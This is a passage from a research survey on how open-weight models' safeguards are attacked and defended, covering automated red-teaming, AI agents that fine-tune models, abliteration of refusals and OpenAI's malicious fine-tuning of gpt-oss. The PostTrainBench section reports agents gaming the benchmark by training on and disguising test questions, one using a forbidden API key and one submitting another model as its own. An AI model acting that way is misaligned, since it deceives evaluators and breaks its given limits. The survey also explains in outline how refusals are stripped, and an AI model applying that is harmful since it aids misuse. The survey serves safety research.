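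OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked again in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded. On one type of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. Wallace and colleagues kept some kinds of attack and whole areas of use out of the training, and on these GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent. The success rate of under 4 percent comes from an attacker that the model had trained against, so a different attacker might do better. GPT-Red had also been trained less on getting models to give harmful answers, which is closer to what refusal training on an open model is meant to prevent.

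Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. A developer of open-weight models can use this cycle to prepare its next release, but the cycle does not improve models that are already public. If the developer also published its trained attacker, people could use it to attack those older models.

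### Automated search as a test of defences

Researchers have long held that a defence must be tested against attacks designed specifically for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed why this matters for language models by using stronger, tailored attacks to get past many published defences. Tailoring an attack takes expert time, which is partly why developers of tamper-resistant training so often tested against a few fixed attacks. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least survive an AI agent's search for attacks.

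Other tools are making such tests cheaper. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark, adapts its prompt injections to each defence with a small number of queries to a language model. It found that some defences still protect an AI agent against these adapted attacks, especially defences built into the system around the model, and that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Developers have also begun to report how well a model resists repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker that uses reinforcement learning.

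Agents can also write defences. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a system of AI agents studies attacks that got through and writes new filters against them. These filters substantially reduced successful attacks in three settings. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) uses a similar process to improve the rules that control an AI agent while it works. The improved defences remained partly effective against attacks that adapted to them, but a version that only checked the agent's actions was weaker. All of these defences are separate from the weights, so they offer little protection once people download a model.

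Before releasing a tamper-resistant model, a developer could have an AI agent attack it. This test would mainly catch known attacks that developers have often failed to try properly, because these agents are best at recombining known attacks. The developer could run the test on a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one, with a fixed budget, and publish the budget and the agent's name. Anyone could then repeat the test with each new generation of agents and see how quickly the safeguard weakens.

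## AI agents that fine-tune models on their own

Tampering changes a model's weights, which takes different work from searching for attack strings. Someone has to choose or write training examples, get the training to run on the available hardware, notice when it goes wrong, and check whether the finished model does what they wanted. These steps are much the same whether the aim is to make a model better at maths or to stop it refusing, so tests of how well agents fine-tune models for harmless purposes roughly measure how much tampering skill an agent could supply.

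### The PostTrainBench test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this work from start to finish. Each agent received a base model, meaning one that has not been post-trained, and a script that scored the model on one target benchmark. It had ten hours, internet access, and one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor. It had no starter code or training data, and nobody to answer its questions.

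The four base models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Two came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one from Google's Gemma 3 family, and one, SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. The seven benchmarks covered school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice, and function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. Each pairing of a model and a benchmark was a separate task, so there were 28 in all.

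The rules forbade training on the benchmark's questions, changing the scoring script, and fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. Another AI system read the code from each run and looked for training on test questions and for swapped models. If it flagged a run, the run received the untouched model's score.

### What the scores measure

Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks in a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (o − b), where b is the untouched model's score and o is the score of the developer's own post-trained version. Benchmarks on which the developers gained little therefore count for more. With these weights, an agent's position between the two reference scores is exactly its average performance gap recovered, the measure that Kaunismaa and colleagues used:

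(S_agent − S_base) / (S_official − S_base) = average over the seven benchmarks of (a − b) / (o − b)

Here S is a weighted score and a is the agent's score on one benchmark. The last column of the table shows the results of applying this formula to the published scores.

| What was scored | Weighted score | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
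| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Untouched base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% | 100% |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and, by Rank and colleagues' estimate, Opus 4.6 roughly six months later. The rise is steep, but the fourth row shows that much of it came from getting models to answer in the right format. Base models often fail a test because they use the wrong one, and a few worked examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training.

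The science questions show how much this can overstate an agent's progress. Guessing gets 25 percent of them right, but the models scored only 8.5 percent before fine-tuning. Opus 4.6 raised the average to 25.5 percent, which is about the same as guessing but counts as closing 61 percent of the gap. Its largest gain was on function calling, where format is a large part of the task and scores rose from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. On competition maths, scores rose only from 1.7 to 5 percent.

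Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach a weighted score of around 30 percent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think scoring much higher will probably require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

Removing a model's refusals changes how it responds and adds little to what it knows, so it resembles the part of the benchmark that agents already did well. Teaching a model a subject that its developer filtered out is closer to the part they did badly. The comparison is loose, since none of the 28 tasks involved a safeguard, but it suggests that agents will learn to remove refusals, which attackers can already do cheaply, before they learn to restore filtered knowledge.

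### Beating the developers on a narrow target

In three cases an agent did better than the company that made the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. On the same benchmark, an agent trained SmolLM3 to score 91 percent, compared with 84 percent for Hugging Face's version. On the science questions, an agent's version of a Google model scored 33 percent, compared with 31 percent for Google's.

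The developers had used far more computing power, but they were trying to produce a model that is good at many things, while the agent had only one target. A person who tampers with a model often has one target too, and may not mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

The Gemma result on function calling may be inflated. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on that benchmark's test questions for three of the four base models. The questions are on Hugging Face in a file labelled as training data. Flagged runs lose their score, so the 89 percent run presumably passed the AI judge's check, but Rank and colleagues say the judge can miss violations.

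### One run, and what it costs

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to make Gemma-3-4B better at programming. It found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to keep test questions out, and started training on about 200,000 examples. That was too many, and the training hit a time limit with about four hours left, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The finished model would not load because a file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. After one more round of training, the model's score had risen from 0 to 37.3 percent.

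None of these steps is advanced, but they include troubleshooting, and Seger and colleagues wrote that practical experience helps when training goes wrong.

The agent's use of Opus 4.5 in that run cost $4.62, and renting the processor costs up to about $30 per task. Rank and colleagues list agent prices "per run" of $600 to $750 with Opus 4.6, about $420 with Opus 4.5 and under $35 with GPT-5.2. These prices appear to cover all 28 tasks, since the $420 for Opus 4.5 is far more than the $4.62 above. If so, one task, including the processor, costs less than $60 with Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.2, which scored almost as well (21.4 percent), it costs a little over $30, mostly for the processor.

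Results varied widely from run to run. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 percent on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, though some of that spread may come from flagged runs. At these prices, a person could repeat a task several times and keep the best model, so the average understates what they would get.

More time did not always help. Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents quit well before the time limit. The software used to run the model also affected results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, and 7.7 percent in an open-source alternative, about the same as with no training.

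### Breaking the rules of the test

The AI judge flagged 23 runs by five agents for using test material. Opus 4.6, the best agent, had 12 of its 84 runs flagged. In one case it copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Other agents read the scoring files and wrote training data to match them.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and the judge flagged none of its runs.

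Two other violations are more relevant to tampering. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI account key that it was told to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that generating training data with the key was forbidden. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had dropped out of the limited text the agent could keep in view. This suggests that instructions are a weak barrier during long tasks.

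In the other case, Kimi K2.5 could not get its fine-tuning to work and submitted Alibaba's finished Qwen3-1.7B as its own. This is cheating on a benchmark, but someone who wanted a model without refusals would not care if an agent failed to remove them itself and instead downloaded a copy from Hugging Face with the refusals already removed. Training on test questions would matter to that person, because it can produce a model that passes the agent's checks and fails on everything else, and a user without expertise would have trouble noticing.

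### Later agents and TrainExplorer

*PostTrainBench*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, follows the benchmark's public leaderboard. *TrainExplorer*, a November 2026 paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reprints public results for newer agents and introduces a new system. All scores below are averages over the four base models.

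| Model doing the training | Agent software | Weighted score | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% |

These agents clearly score above the 18.1 percent that worked examples alone achieve, and most score above the 30 percent that Rank and colleagues thought would be easy to reach. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scores about four points below the best closed model.

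TrainExplorer is designed to avoid settling on one way of training and then only adjusting it, as ordinary agents tend to do. Before any training, it lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes a change, another carries it out, and a third compares the result with the earlier version. The agents change only one component at a time so they can tell what caused a gain or loss. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between consecutive runs 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for Claude Code.

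TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code when both used GLM-5.2. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B alone, the full system scored 37.8 percent, compared with 32.5 percent without the planning stage and 34.2 percent without the rule of making one change at a time. Organising a model's work better can therefore help as much as using a newer model, which matters if the strongest closed models refuse to help.

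The ranking at the top of the table is less certain than the precise scores make it look. The TrainExplorer team ran its own system but copied the general agents' scores from the public results. TrainExplorer also keeps whichever model scored highest on the benchmark during its search. The team tests that model three more times, which reduces the effect of luck on the final score but does not remove any fitting to the test questions. On competition maths, the best score during one search was 33.3 percent, while the highest final score for any of the four base models was 26.7 percent.

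A larger problem is that the paper describes no audit for cheating like the one in PostTrainBench, whose penalties can sharply lower an agent's score. On function calling, Kimi K3's score is identical to the untouched model's for three of the four base models. The judge may have flagged those runs, or they may have failed. If Kimi K3 had matched TrainExplorer's 92 percent on that benchmark, its weighted score would have been about 38 percent, within a point of TrainExplorer's. The broad finding that agents improved a great deal during 2026 does not depend on any of this.

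The starting model also limits what an agent can do. TrainExplorer reached 49.5 percent with Qwen3-4B, compared with 63.8 percent for Alibaba's own version, and 33.1 percent with Gemma-3-4B, compared with 46.6 percent for Google's. The Gemma model it trained got no competition maths problems right.

### Agents that put refusals back

The same skill can restore a safeguard. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a short LessWrong post, describes giving GPT-6.1 Sol a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone else had abliterated. The agent had one GPU and 12 hours to make the model safe again without making it useless.

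GPT-6.1 Sol wrote example conversations in which the model declines a harmful request, explains why and offers an acceptable alternative. It fine-tuned the model on them, tested the result, revised the conversations and started again from the abliterated copy. It could score its attempts as often as it liked on 338 questions. Skye and Eam withheld another 337 until the agent had chosen its final version. That version was trained on 1,098 different conversations. Some questions were harmful requests, and others were harmless but sounded dangerous. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every answer three times.

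| Share of gradings on the reserved questions | Google's release | Abliterated copy | Repaired copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, model helped | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Harmless request, model refused | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The repaired copy gave less harmful help than Google's original but refused about three times as many harmless requests. That exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set in advance, a rise of five points over the abliterated copy. The test was fairly easy because the reserved questions came from the same two collections as the practice questions. It is unknown how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of requests.

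Anthropic has built related systems for its own models. According to Skye and Eam, Anvil uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards, and A3 generates examples and fine-tunes a model to correct a safety problem. A3 follows a fixed pipeline, while GPT-6.1 Sol could choose its own approach.

### Why repair does not cancel out attack

Every attacker can use the same stripped copy of a model, but a repair changes only the repairer's own copy. Google could use an agent to strengthen the next Gemma's safeguards, and a company that runs Gemma for its customers could replace its copy overnight. Someone who had unknowingly downloaded a stripped model could fix it in half a day. But most people who download an abliterated model presumably want one that doesn't refuse, so they have no reason to repair it.

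As far as anyone knows, the repair is also no harder to undo than the original safeguard. Skye and Eam restored refusals with light fine-tuning, a kind of change that O'Brien and colleagues compare to a thin wrapper, but did not report attacking the repaired model again. Abliteration involves no ordinary training, while the repair took more than a thousand example conversations and 12 hours.

When the safeguard is refusal training, agents probably save defenders more work than attackers, because removing refusals already took little work. But that saving doesn't reach the copies that matter most. The balance is different when the safeguard is filtered training data, because an attacker has to train the missing knowledge into the model. An agent that can gather text, run the training and fix its failures removes work that was still holding some people back. A defender who later gets the retrained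 copy could teach it to refuse, but the knowledge would already be in the weights.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The largest model in PostTrainBench has 4 billion parameters, and the one that Skye and Eam repaired has 12 billion. Both fit on one graphics processor. The leading open-weight models are many times larger and must be fine-tuned across several processors, which adds new ways to fail. Rank and colleagues and the TrainExplorer team both list fine-tuning at this scale as untested. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* often failed because they could not get unfamiliar research software to run, so good results on small, well-documented models may not carry over.

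PostTrainBench also starts from base models, which have no refusals and no defences against training, so fine-tuning does what the agent expects. If a defence such as SEAM ruined the model during fine-tuning, the agent would have to work out why, which could be hard for current agents. Every agent in the study by Rank and colleagues relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), which is also the attack that most defences simulate. Only the Claude models added reinforcement learning, and only on some tasks. An agent that rarely changes its strategy would do badly against a defence built to stop that strategy. TrainExplorer changes strategy more often, but its ideas come from published papers. The team notes that it may get little guidance in fields with few papers, and there may be none on how to break a new defence.

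The benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent would agree to help with harmful work, since every task is harmless. Rank and colleagues propose later tests that prompt agents to do harmful things during training, such as planting hidden behaviour in a model. The repair experiment gives a small hint of how closed models behave near dangerous subjects. Skye and Eam left biological and medical questions out of their data to avoid triggering safeguards, even though they were trying to make a model safer. An attacker who ran into the same safeguards could switch to a downloaded agent. If the public results are a fair guide, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K3 would lower the weighted score by about four points.

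## Ready-made tools and AI guidance for people without expertise

AI agents and ordinary software can both supply skill that a person lacks. The best-documented case of less skill being needed after a model's release involves a free software tool that a programmer published in late 2025. It automates abliteration, so people no longer have to understand a model's internals to suppress its refusals.

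### Why a single edit can suppress refusals

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a model refuses a request, these numbers shift in much the same way whatever the subject, and that the refusal depends largely on this shift. Refusal training therefore seems to give the model one fairly simple internal signal that triggers refusals. Editing the weights so that the model no longer produces this signal suppresses refusals on almost every subject at once.

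The model's knowledge does not depend on the refusal signal, so abliteration leaves it nearly intact. Abliteration also adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned a subject will stop refusing questions about it but still answer them badly.

### How much the tool changed

10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Makers published about 89 such original models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, so new accounts began publishing them about three times as fast as before.

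The tool explains only part of this growth. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. People made the rest, roughly 150 a month, in other ways or at least without leaving a trace of the tool, and that is still well above the earlier average. Production was probably rising already. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that the monthly number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

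The *Financial Times* tried the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3, in a report that *The Irish Times* also published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Removing the guardrails took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. Toxicology references list lethal doses, so the test shows that the model had stopped refusing but gives little evidence of how useful its answers were.

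Meta had released Llama 3.3 almost a year before the tool came out. The model's safeguards stayed the same during that time, but the skill needed to remove them fell to almost nothing. There is no such delay for newer models. The tool's author told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

He also claimed that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. No independent party appears to have checked either number. The figures from 10a Labs imply that people had made about 800 originals with the tool by early March 2026, although 38 percent of the originals it counted carry no sign of which tool made them. His total could still be right if it includes repackaged copies and models from later months. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people are involved, since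 one person or automated program can download a model many times.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models.

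| Who counted | What they counted on Hugging Face | Published | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models | August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Uncensored models | October 2025 | 8,608 |
| NPR | Abliterated models only | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | September 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies of uncensored models | September 2026 | 8,164 |

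10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the models and had nobody check the results, so its counts are approximate too. Altered models may also still refuse some unsafe requests. The models that Sokhansanj studied complied with 74.1 percent of them on average.

### Ordinary software against the weakest safeguard

This history supports only part of the argument about later AI systems. The tool is ordinary software that automates a method researchers had already published, and it would work just as well if no AI model had improved since 2024. It removes refusal training, which experts could already undo cheaply, so the cost to the best-informed attacker, S(t), barely changed. But more people could now carry out the attack themselves.

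The monthly figures overstate the effect even for amateurs, because most did not need to alter a model themselves. They could download one that somebody else had altered, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did for their experiments. 10a Labs found that each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, in compressed formats that suit home computers.

10a Labs also examined 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend uncensored models. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the abliteration tool appeared, and coincided with improvements in software that makes models easy to download and run. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the difficulty of running an altered model had held amateurs back more than the difficulty of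 making one.

A company now sells browser access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026). Its co-founder says the aim is to help defenders by letting them imitate attackers. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

The tool therefore made the most difference for models that nobody had altered yet, such as new releases and obscure or customised ones.

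### What AI guidance could add where no simple tool exists

No comparable tool appears to exist for models trained on filtered data, and one would be harder to build. Abliteration is easy to automate because much the same short procedure works on many chat models. A person undoing the filtering has to find accurate text on the missing subject, get a training run to work, and judge whether the model's new answers are right. A fixed program can't handle every problem that might arise in those steps.

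An AI system could help most with the training run, since agents already fine-tune small models without human help. Its help with writing the training text is less certain, because a closed system may refuse and an open one may make mistakes. Judging the fine-tuned model's answers would remain hard, because someone who cannot tell whether a chemical procedure would work also cannot tell whether an AI system's opinion of it is sound. Even the AI judge in the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues often missed errors. Fool's Gold, the defence that gives false answers after tampering, relies on this difficulty.

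A single expert can remove a safeguard for everyone by publishing an altered copy of the model, but someone with the skill has to want to do it. Many such people want to remove refusal training, because models that don't refuse are in demand for purposes unrelated to weapons, such as writing erotica or testing computer security. Far fewer would want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and those who know enough to do it well may be unwilling to publish the result. If none of them does, everyone else would still need the skill to do it themselves, and better AI guidance could make a real difference to them.

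### The missing evidence on novices

No published user study or randomised trial appears to have tested whether people without expertise can remove a model's safeguards with help from an AI system. There also seems to be no public incident report of anyone doing so.

The available anecdotes describe people using altered models or looking for them. NPR, citing the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended the abliteration tool to another who wanted AI for scam calls. Neither account shows that these people altered a model themselves, and the first relies on the chat room member's own word.

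Expert opinion suggests that removing safeguards now takes less skill, but again because of software. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the *Financial Times* that removing safety features used to take a more informed and persistent person. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that senior data scientists once did this work and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing and worked with the *Financial Times* on the newspaper's tests.

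Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries more about models encouraging people than about the information they provide. Some abliterated models respond with cheerful approval when a user talks about building a bomb, which he fears could push an isolated person further. A model needs no hazardous knowledge to do this, so filtering its training data would not prevent it, and an old model might do it about as well as a new one.

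A trial could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could ask volunteers who have never trained a model to teach a small model a harmless subject it lacks, with a fixed amount of computing and time. Each volunteer would be randomly assigned to use web search alone, an AI assistant, or an agent that can run code. If 10 percent succeeded with web search and 30 percent with an assistant, about 60 volunteers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The researchers could also record where each person got stuck. Repeating the trial with each new generation of assistants could show whether the barrier falls as AI systems improve, which counts of abliterated models cannot show.

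### How lawmakers and hosting sites have responded

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried abliterated models at a closed briefing by NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste* (2026), a Romanian account based on reporting by Politico, describes a test in which researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one produced step-by-step instructions. The demonstration is better evidence that abliterated models comply with such requests than that they are dangerous, because a plan can alarm legislators without being workable.

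Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that "guardrails need to be attached", according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). But the tool removes the guardrails attached to open-weight models. Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software available on "kind of the black market", but WNYC's copy of the NPR story points out that people get these models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary websites.

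In June, Ogles told a hearing that the committee and the House select committee on China had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The investigation concerns Chinese models in general. If it aimed to limit altered models, it would miss most of them, because 10a Labs traced 57 percent to Western models and 38 percent to Chinese ones, though the Chinese share of new ones has been close to half since mid-2025.

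In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the model-hosting site Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings about models that Australians had used to make child sexual abuse material. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to limit its misuse for such material or for pro-terror material. If Hugging Face fails to enforce the terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. These duties cover particular kinds of content, and uploading a model does not obviously breach them just because the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

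Enforcement has been light. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models carried a flag under Hugging Face's content policy, a warning label that leaves the model available. In 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics audited image tools on the site and found that only 3 percent checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. GitHub told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could misuse, because such code has educational value.

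Takedowns would work best against the accounts that repackage models, since three of them made 52 percent of the copies 10a Labs counted. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says copies of the models persist elsewhere. The abliteration tool's author is also preparing for hosting sites to remove altered models. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted AI, they will keep their power permanently, and he wants his tool to stay available.

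Removing an abliterated model from a hosting site achieves little when anyone can make another in ten minutes. Removal would achieve more if someone had used scarce text and expertise to restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data, because few people could make a replacement. AI guidance that let amateurs restore that knowledge would weaken both the filtering safeguard and the effect of removing such models.

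## OpenAI's risk estimate for gpt-oss, and how release decisions treat future attacks

A developer can fully prevent later attacks on a model only by not publishing its weights, and it has to decide based on the attack methods that exist at the time. To inform its decision about gpt-oss, OpenAI ran its own attacks on the model. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

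### Why OpenAI trained the model to be dangerous

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore used what they call malicious fine-tuning, training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then measured its capabilities. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

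OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI systems that improve AI systems. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought the model was far from dangerous in this area and that a little more training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used what they describe as OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning.

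Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability, and then trained it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets. Early tests had shown that it trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

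### The comparison with o3 and with other open models

OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level of danger at which its rules require stronger protections. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

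| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
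| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |

Malicious fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and from its use of a browser. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. When it failed them, it was mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and training on more hacking challenges did little to fix these problems.

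Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. They also compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, with the same models. On most biology tests, at least one of the other models already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

### How the results supported release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to High capability in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release, along with other factors.

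The first conclusion held only narrowly in biology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. The case that a model similar to o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on this weakness. Weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

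Fine-tuned gpt-oss still fell short of experts on ProtocolQA despite the extra training data, and every model fell short on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. But a later attack might only have to improve the model's protocol troubleshooting to change the conclusion.

The second conclusion depends less on the date. Better fine-tuning methods will also work on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, so they won't necessarily make gpt-oss riskier relative to those models. But Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could each add only a little risk and together bring open models to a dangerous level. They recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

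### What the estimate covers

"Worst-case" in the paper's title means the worst that one team at OpenAI could achieve in 2025 with its own data, methods and budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a worse result may have been possible. Their training sets were fairly small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not add back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

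OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers may not gain quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering did not work. Both could be right, because if the filter removed little knowledge, an attacker would have little to restore. *Deep Ignorance* tested much more thorough filtering.

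Because gpt-oss has weak filtering and fine-tuning removes its refusals, its limited ability is the main constraint on the harm it can cause. A model whose weights are already public can become more capable when better teacher models appear, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

Wallace and colleagues asked how much stronger methods could raise the scores and how easily someone could use them after the release, but they answered with the methods then available. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably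 deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

One of these extra methods used a stronger model, a precursor to o3, as a teacher. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on the teacher's successful attempts at hacking challenges, but the scores did not improve. This is evidence that not every stronger teacher produces large gains in every field. However, this teacher was not far ahead of gpt-oss, and the training set covered only some of the practice challenges. The result is weak evidence about what a teacher several generations newer could do.

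The paper does not explicitly allow for later methods. Its closest statement about the future is that even small open models may reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, which concerns models that have not been built yet.

OpenAI's choice of attacker implicitly leaves some margin for future attacks. Few people have OpenAI's training methods and millions of dollars for computing, so the estimate probably overstates what a typical attacker could do in 2025, and it may continue to do so for some years as ordinary attackers catch up. The margin is much smaller for a well-funded group. It also covers gains in skill and money but not better teacher models, because nobody could train gpt-oss on the answers of a model that did not exist yet.

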